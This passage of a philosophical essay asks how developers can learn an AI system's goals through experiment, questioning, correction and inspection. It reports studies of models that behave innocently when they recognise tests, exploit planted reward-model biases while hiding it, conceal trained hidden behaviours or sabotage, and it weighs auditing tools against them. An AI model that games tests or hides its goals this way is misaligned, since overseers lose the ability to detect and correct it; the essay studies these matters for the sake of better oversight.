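*Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, raises a better objection to the comparison with science. It suggests that we may be entitled to prefer simple explanations of nature, but that training a model can have complicated consequences that nobody intended and that appear only when conditions change. This is a good reason to trust simplicity less, but it depends on how training shapes models, not on the number of possible rules.

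Arvan's example combines two rules that need different treatment. A model that starts lying on an arbitrary date is like quus, and without some cause for the change there is no more reason to expect it than to expect steel to fail on that date. A model that starts lying when nobody can correct it any longer is different, because a system with goals its developers would reject has a motive to hide them until then. Arvan also points out that no test has given a model actual control of, say, a country's infrastructure, and that developers can only simulate this. They therefore lack evidence from the situations in which a model with hidden goals would be expected to behave differently from an aligned one. This gives developers a reason to doubt their evidence about such situations, but it doesn't show that reliable alignment is impossible.

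### Models that recognise a test

Unlike steel, some AI models also apparently behave differently when they are being tested. According to *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that models could tell when they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass tests they would otherwise have failed. MIRI, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, cited this in 2026 as evidence that developers have little control over their systems. Arvan likewise wrote that models give the answers they predict will satisfy experimenters.

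A model can behave better in tests without plotting anything. Tests may have a recognisable style, and the model may have learned to be more careful when it sees it. Either way, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence. Suppose developers are trying to work out whether a model always behaves well or misbehaves in a fifth of situations unless it recognises a test. The model then passes twenty tests.

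- If the bad model never recognises a test, it has a chance of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, of passing all twenty. The clean record is about 87 times as likely to come from the good model.
- If it recognises nine tests in ten, it misbehaves in only 2 per cent of them and passes all twenty with a chance of 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The record is now only 1.5 times as likely to come from the good model.
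- If it recognises every test, it is certain to pass, and the record is no evidence at all.

In the middle case, it would take about 220 clean tests to provide as much evidence as twenty would if the bad model never recognised a test. Even this figure assumes that recognising one test doesn't make the model more likely to recognise the next. If the tests all share a feature that lets the model recognise them, adding more won't help.

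Bad behaviour can also be hard to interpret when a model recognises that a situation is staged. A model that takes a staged emergency for fiction may do something it wouldn't do if it thought the people were real. So developers can't clearly interpret a pass or a failure until they know what the model took the situation to be.

One advantage of observing a system in ordinary use is that the situations aren't staged, so the system has less reason to take them for tests. But ordinary use seldom helps developers distinguish the goals they most need to tell apart, because few users put a system in a position to do serious harm that nobody could stop.

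## What testing, questioning and correction add

A developer who wants to know whether the parcel robot is heading for the delivery point or the charger can move the charger to cell 1 herself instead of waiting for a cleaner to move it. She then sees whether the robot goes left, towards the charger, or right, towards the delivery point. If it goes right, it may only be heading as far right as it can, so for the next run she puts the delivery point in cell 2. Two runs are enough to decide between the three goals.

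The developer can do four things besides watch the robot. She can choose the situations it faces, ask it where it is going if it can talk, tell it that it went the wrong way and see what it does next, and look through its program and training data. Choosing the situations, for example by moving the charger, is an ordinary experiment that would work as well on a mouse. Reading the program and the data doesn't involve dealing with a mind either, any more than taking an X-ray does. Questioning does, because an answer is evidence of the robot's goal only if the robot understood the question and tends to answer truthfully. Correction may or may not involve dealing with a mind. A reward can change what a robot does much as food changes what a pigeon does, but a robot that accepted a correction would have to treat the developer's judgement as a reason to think it had gone wrong.

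These differences can blur, because a model that recognises a test responds partly to what the tester seems to want. An experiment on the model can then become something like a conversation without the tester noticing.

### How much experiments can reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's rewards if she could choose its environments. They assumed that the agent always acts in the best way for its rewards, that the rewards stay the same from one environment to the next, and that each reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. They also assumed that the observer sees what the agent would do in every state. In the strongest version she can decide where every action leads, as if she could rebuild the corridor at will. She then proceeds in two stages:

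1. She sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is worth at least as much. All the pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, she offers the agent a choice between staying for good and a lottery that sends it for good to either the best state or the worst. If it turns down an even chance, the state is worth at least half as much as the best one, counting the worst as 0 and the best as 1. She then adjusts the odds and tries again.

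With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best state and ten more find the worst. Another ten locate the value of every other state to within a thousandth, because each experiment halves the remaining range. Doubling the number of states adds only two experiments.

However many experiments she runs, she can't fully identify the agent's rewards. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, still doesn't change the agent's behavior. Amin and Singh regard such reward functions as different ways of writing down the same incentives, like prices in dollars and in cents. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent values every state equally, since such an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another and might happen to behave exactly like an agent with a goal. They can't rule out the anti-rational robot either, because only the assumption that the agent acts optimally excludes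 it.

A real experimenter can't make the robot jump from one end of the corridor to the other, but she can move things about. Suppose the robot gets 1 for delivering and some unknown amount *c* for reaching the charger, that either ends the run, and that each step of delay still reduces a reward to 0.9 of its value. She puts the charger one step to the left and moves the delivery point further and further to the right:

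- With the delivery point seven steps away, delivering is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The robot goes right, so *c* is at most 0.53.
- With the delivery point eight steps away, delivering is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The robot goes left, so *c* is at least 0.48.

Amin and Singh describe a maze of this kind, where moving the walls reveals that an agent will settle for a smaller reward when the larger one is too far away. They proved that an experimenter who always picks the environment expected to rule out the most possibilities needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible method. In their simulations, an agent in a grid of 100 squares received 10 points for one square, 1 point for each of five others and nothing elsewhere. The best method that used a single maze misjudged the reward for at least one square by more than 5 points.

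Cooperation doesn't make up for a lack of variety in tasks. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and a machine act in the same environment, and the person can help the machine work out what she wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that as long as they share only one task, several reward functions will still fit her behavior. If the delivery point and the charger are always in the same place, the machine can't tell from her moves which one she wants to reach, even if she is trying to help.

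Developers can run far more experiments on AI systems than anyone could on people. Carlsmith, in an essay on controlling the motives of AI systems, notes that they can quickly try a model on an enormous range of inputs, then vary the circumstances of any bad behaviour until they find what triggers it. Like Arvan, he accepts that developers can't safely test what a model would do with real power, but he thinks confidence is still possible. He is sure, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. But an AI system may be trying to mislead the people who test it. Amin and Singh's agent never does this, because it acts in each environment as its rewards there require, whatever the experimenter concludes.

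### Looking for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a goal that a model was hiding. Developers often train models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the team gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model learned to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide that it did so.

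Four teams that didn't know what the model had learned then investigated it, and three found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the teams' methods included behavioural tests, tools for inspecting the model's internals and analysis of its training data, and that success relied heavily on samples of that data. The team without samples failed. One game with four teams can't show how much each method contributed, but the successful teams seem to have learned more from the model's training data than from talking to it.

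Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model for other researchers to test their methods on. *Diff Mining* describes a method that compares the model's next-word predictions before and after the special training. The words whose predicted probability rose most included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which belong to two of the 52 beliefs, and "AI", which points to what all 52 have in common. *Split Personality Training* (2026) adds a second "honest persona" to a model, which stays inactive during normal use. When researchers switched it on, it reported that the model was exploiting a bias and identified the bias. Although this resembles questioning the model, researchers trained the persona for this purpose, so its report is more like an instrument reading than a confession by the original model.

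A single planted objective is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Further training taught them all not to confess. Another language model then made 16 attempts to identify each version's hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

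| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts that made the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Replies after an internal adjustment towards honesty | 22.3% |

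The three best tools make the model produce text in unusual conditions instead of questioning it, so they too are experiments. Some versions of the model praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed them but treated other people normally, and ordinary conversation rarely exposed this. When one of these tools made such a model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the bias in 14 or 15 attempts out of 16. Adjusting models to be more honest did harm because it made them admit to faults they didn't have.

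Most of the gains came from the versions trained on documents. The versions that learned from conversations and were then trained with a penalty for confessing were the hardest to audit. The average success rate with them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. It isn't clear which versions most resemble a system that acquired a bad goal by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that the checks the models' makers had run predicted how much the auditing tools would reveal. So an audit's success depends partly on the test model.

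Questioning works well if the answers are honest. *Pando* (2026) compared models that explained their decisions faithfully, models that gave no explanation and models that gave misleading ones. Questioning the faithful models worked at least as well as every method of inspecting their internals. With the other models, some inspection methods helped. Concealment can make questioning less reliable for the same reason. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

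### Reading the mind from the machine

The auditors who looked at training data and internal states were more like Lewis's interpreter, who has all the physical facts, than Davidson's, who has only behaviour. In 1974 Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew everything about him as a physical system. He said this was not a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about anyone. David Chalmers replies in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that developers come close to knowing that much about an AI system. They have the network's weights, its activity on each input and its training history, and they can find out what it would do in other conditions.

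He proposes using these facts, together with facts about the system's surroundings, to work out its attitudes. The ideal result would be a *thought log*, a running list of what the system believes and wants. A chess program's log might record that it wants to win, gives a certain queen move an 80 per cent chance of winning, and so intends to make that move. Knowing which concepts are active inside a system isn't enough to produce such a log. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. And a system that represents a group of people as often refused loans may believe that this happens or may be trying to make it happen.

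Existing methods are far from producing a thought log. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and could then read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. But they could do this only because they already knew where the pieces were, and it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals. Another method picks out single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but not whole thoughts. Models can also write out their reasoning, but these accounts often misreport how they reached the answer. Chalmers expects the project to take decades. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks that identifying beliefs and desires inside AI systems will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, partly because probes trained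 to detect what a model holds true have failed even on negated sentences.

Inspection can help without producing a thought log, however. Some of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained were secretly biased against AI regulation. In one group of these models, conversation alone exposed the bias in 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that listed the concepts active in the model turned up regulation and criticism of governments. This gave the investigator a hypothesis to test in conversation, and it then exposed the bias in 8 of 16 attempts.

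Even with more facts, an interpreter needs some principle that connects them with goals, since a system's weights aren't labelled as desires. Chalmers relies on much the same link between belief, desire and action as Stalnaker does. Chalmers thinks this link is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are, and it rules out the anti-rational robot. So Lewis's approach chiefly helps where the interpreter lacks facts, as developers do when they can't observe a system in the situations that matter. It doesn't require anyone to interact with the system, just as Karl, the person interpreted in Lewis's example, could be asleep while he is interpreted.

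### Whether correction finds a goal or makes one

In all these studies, the system has a goal before anyone investigates it. Amin and Singh's agent already has its rewards when the experiments begin, and the 2025 model already had its objective when the audits began. On this *evidential reading*, interaction at most gives better evidence of that existing goal. The audits support only a modest version of this reading, because the teams got better evidence from reading training data than from questioning the model. The audits count against the stronger evidential claim that nobody can find out a system's goal without interacting with it.

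On the *constitutive reading*, correction helps to make it determinate which norm a system follows. This can be true only if the norm wasn't fully determinate beforehand. Suppose that training has left the robot with inconsistent habits. When the charger and the delivery point are in different places, it hesitates and then goes to either one, with no pattern that anyone could find by looking inside. There may then be no fact about whether it was ever trying to deliver. After the developer has corrected it a few dozen times, it heads for the delivery point wherever that is. Her corrections have given it a goal that it didn't have before.

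But she could have fixed a sensor to the delivery point to reward the robot automatically, and the robot would have ended up the same. Training in situations where the two goals required different actions made its goal determinate, and no mind had to judge each run. So the example shows that correction can cause a system to have a definite goal, but not that having one consists in being open to correction by others.

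The constitutive reading is more plausible for standards that depend on how people judge. Suppose the developers want the robot to refuse damaged parcels, and it has learned its own way of identifying them, which so far has led it to refuse the same parcels they would have. If it ignores every complaint about a new case, it still has a rule of some kind, but on Pettit's account of shared rules there is little reason to say that it is trying to follow theirs. So openness to correction may be part of following a shared norm, even if it isn't part of having a goal. The robot can be open to correction in this sense before anyone has complained, as long as it would respond to a complaint.

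Any finite number of corrections fits many rules, but when a new case comes up, the developers can keep comparing their judgements with the robot's, as they do with each other's.

### Teaching by shared practice

Wittgenstein's remarks about rules have also prompted practical advice on aligning AI with what people want. A developer who dislikes a result often adds an exception to her instructions, or tries to list in advance everything she cares about. If she tells a robot to fit as many oranges as possible into a crate, it may squash them, and if she forbids squashing, it may peel them. Each further instruction can go wrong in a way she didn't foresee, just as the pupil who wrote 1004 could misunderstand any explanation of "the same". On a Wittgensteinian view, people mostly avoid this trouble with one another because they have similar training and ways of living, not because their instructions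 are complete.

The advice is therefore to train a system on instructions together with examples of how people who understand each other respond to them, in as many circumstances as possible. Trainers should also let the system try for itself and tell it only whether the result was satisfactory, because it could misunderstand an explanation just as it could misunderstand an instruction. Since people of different backgrounds expect different things from the same words, trainers should record who made each judgement, or developers should build different systems for different groups.

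Much of this resembles what developers already do when they train models on people's ratings, and it is sensible as a causal claim about how to teach. The advice to withhold reasons is more doubtful. Suppose the robot leaves a wet parcel on the wrong doorstep late at night, and the trainer says only "unsatisfactory". The trainer might be objecting to the wetness, the address or the hour. A reason can be misunderstood, but it usually rules out more interpretations than a bare verdict, and the trainer can see from the robot's next attempt whether it understood.

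Vishwarupe and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Wittgenstein. A user and a model may both speak of fairness without meaning the same thing by it. If the model explains why it changes an answer, the user can see how it applies the word, and the two can discover that they apply it differently. When the model instead gives in because the user insists, it just repeats the user's own usage, and their apparent agreement hides the difference. The exchange of reasons is therefore part of the evidence for whether they mean the same thing.

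Shared practice gives the least guidance in cases that are new to everybody. If a chess player knocks over some pieces and uses up her time putting them back, players may disagree about whether that time should count. People usually settle such questions by talking and then go by what they decided. Some who take a Wittgensteinian view doubt that a machine could do this, because they think machines follow rules mechanically. That may be true of a pocket calculator, but a language model will readily give an opinion on whether the time should count. It is not yet clear whether it would reach the same conclusions as people and change its opinion for the same sorts of reasons.

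### What accepting a correction would be

Suppose the developer tells the robot that it shouldn't have left a parcel out in the rain, and it brings the parcel in. The robot may have learned to keep parcels dry, or to bring in any parcel she mentions. Fleig-Goldstein, following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, distinguishes behaving as a norm requires from being committed to it. Someone committed to a norm may break it, but they must be prepared to criticise themselves or accept criticism when they do, and to try to do better. This commitment is close to what Pettit's humanoids acquire when they learn that they can be wrong about tigroos.

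The developer could look for signs in the robot's later behaviour that it accepted the correction for the reason she gave. If it did, it should also keep parcels away from a lawn sprinkler, though not from the shade, and it should do so even when she isn't there. It should be less moved by a complaint about a parcel that it left in the dry. And, as Pettit's example of the eleven companions suggests, it should reconsider if it learns that she had been looking at a photograph of another porch. None of these signs is conclusive, and people regularly fail to show some of them, but together they are hard to explain if the robot is only doing whatever stops the complaints.

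Fleig-Goldstein proposes a single test. A system is committed to a norm if and only if it has a *meta-reflective capacity*, meaning that when its own limitations change, it changes its way of thinking to keep doing as well as it can. A robot with a failing camera, for example, might start reading the labels twice. The constraints under which it stops adapting show how strong its commitment is. An experimenter can apply the test without finding beliefs inside the machine, and habit alone is not enough to pass it. But a robot that wanted only to please the developer could also start reading the labels twice, because she gets cross about wrong addresses. The test may show that a system is committed to something, but the developer would still have to vary the situation to find out what.

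### What correction changes, and who can do it

Correction differs from the other three inquiries because it is meant to change what is being studied. A teacher who has corrected a pupil can no longer find out how he would have gone on without the correction. The developer of an AI model can find this out by correcting one copy of the model and leaving another as it was. She can also give two copies different corrections, or repeat the training without a lesson she suspects of doing harm. Nobody can do this with a child, so the objection that correction spoils the evidence is weaker for AI systems than for people.

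A more serious danger is that correction will teach a system only to please. The models in the *AuditBench* study often confessed their hidden behaviour when asked. After researchers trained them not to, they confessed far less but still behaved the same way. The researchers did this on purpose, but a developer who marked down every answer in which a model admitted to something bad might get the same result by accident, and would then mistake the silence for improvement. Carlsmith warns that trainers may also instil the motives they hoped to prevent if they reward a model for lies or cheating they haven't noticed. He adds that the consequences of such mistakes are uncertain, since a model that cheats on its tasks won't necessarily try to take over the world.

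Corrections needn't come from developers. A user can point out a mistake, another model can check an answer, and a crash can reveal an error to whoever wrote the program, even though the program has no view on the matter. Developers needn't do the questioning either, and in the *AuditBench* study the questioner wasn't human. Developers can usually see and change more than users can. They have the training data, the model's weights and the earlier versions that *Diff Mining* needs for its comparison, and their corrections can change the model itself, which users' corrections seldom do. Outside researchers who have a model's weights can inspect it and retrain a copy, but they may know little about how it was developed.

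People can test, question and correct a system they didn't build. Its developers know what they meant to teach it, which can mislead them about what it learned. The teams that found the objective in 2025 hadn't trained the model, and they succeeded after they got access to its training data.
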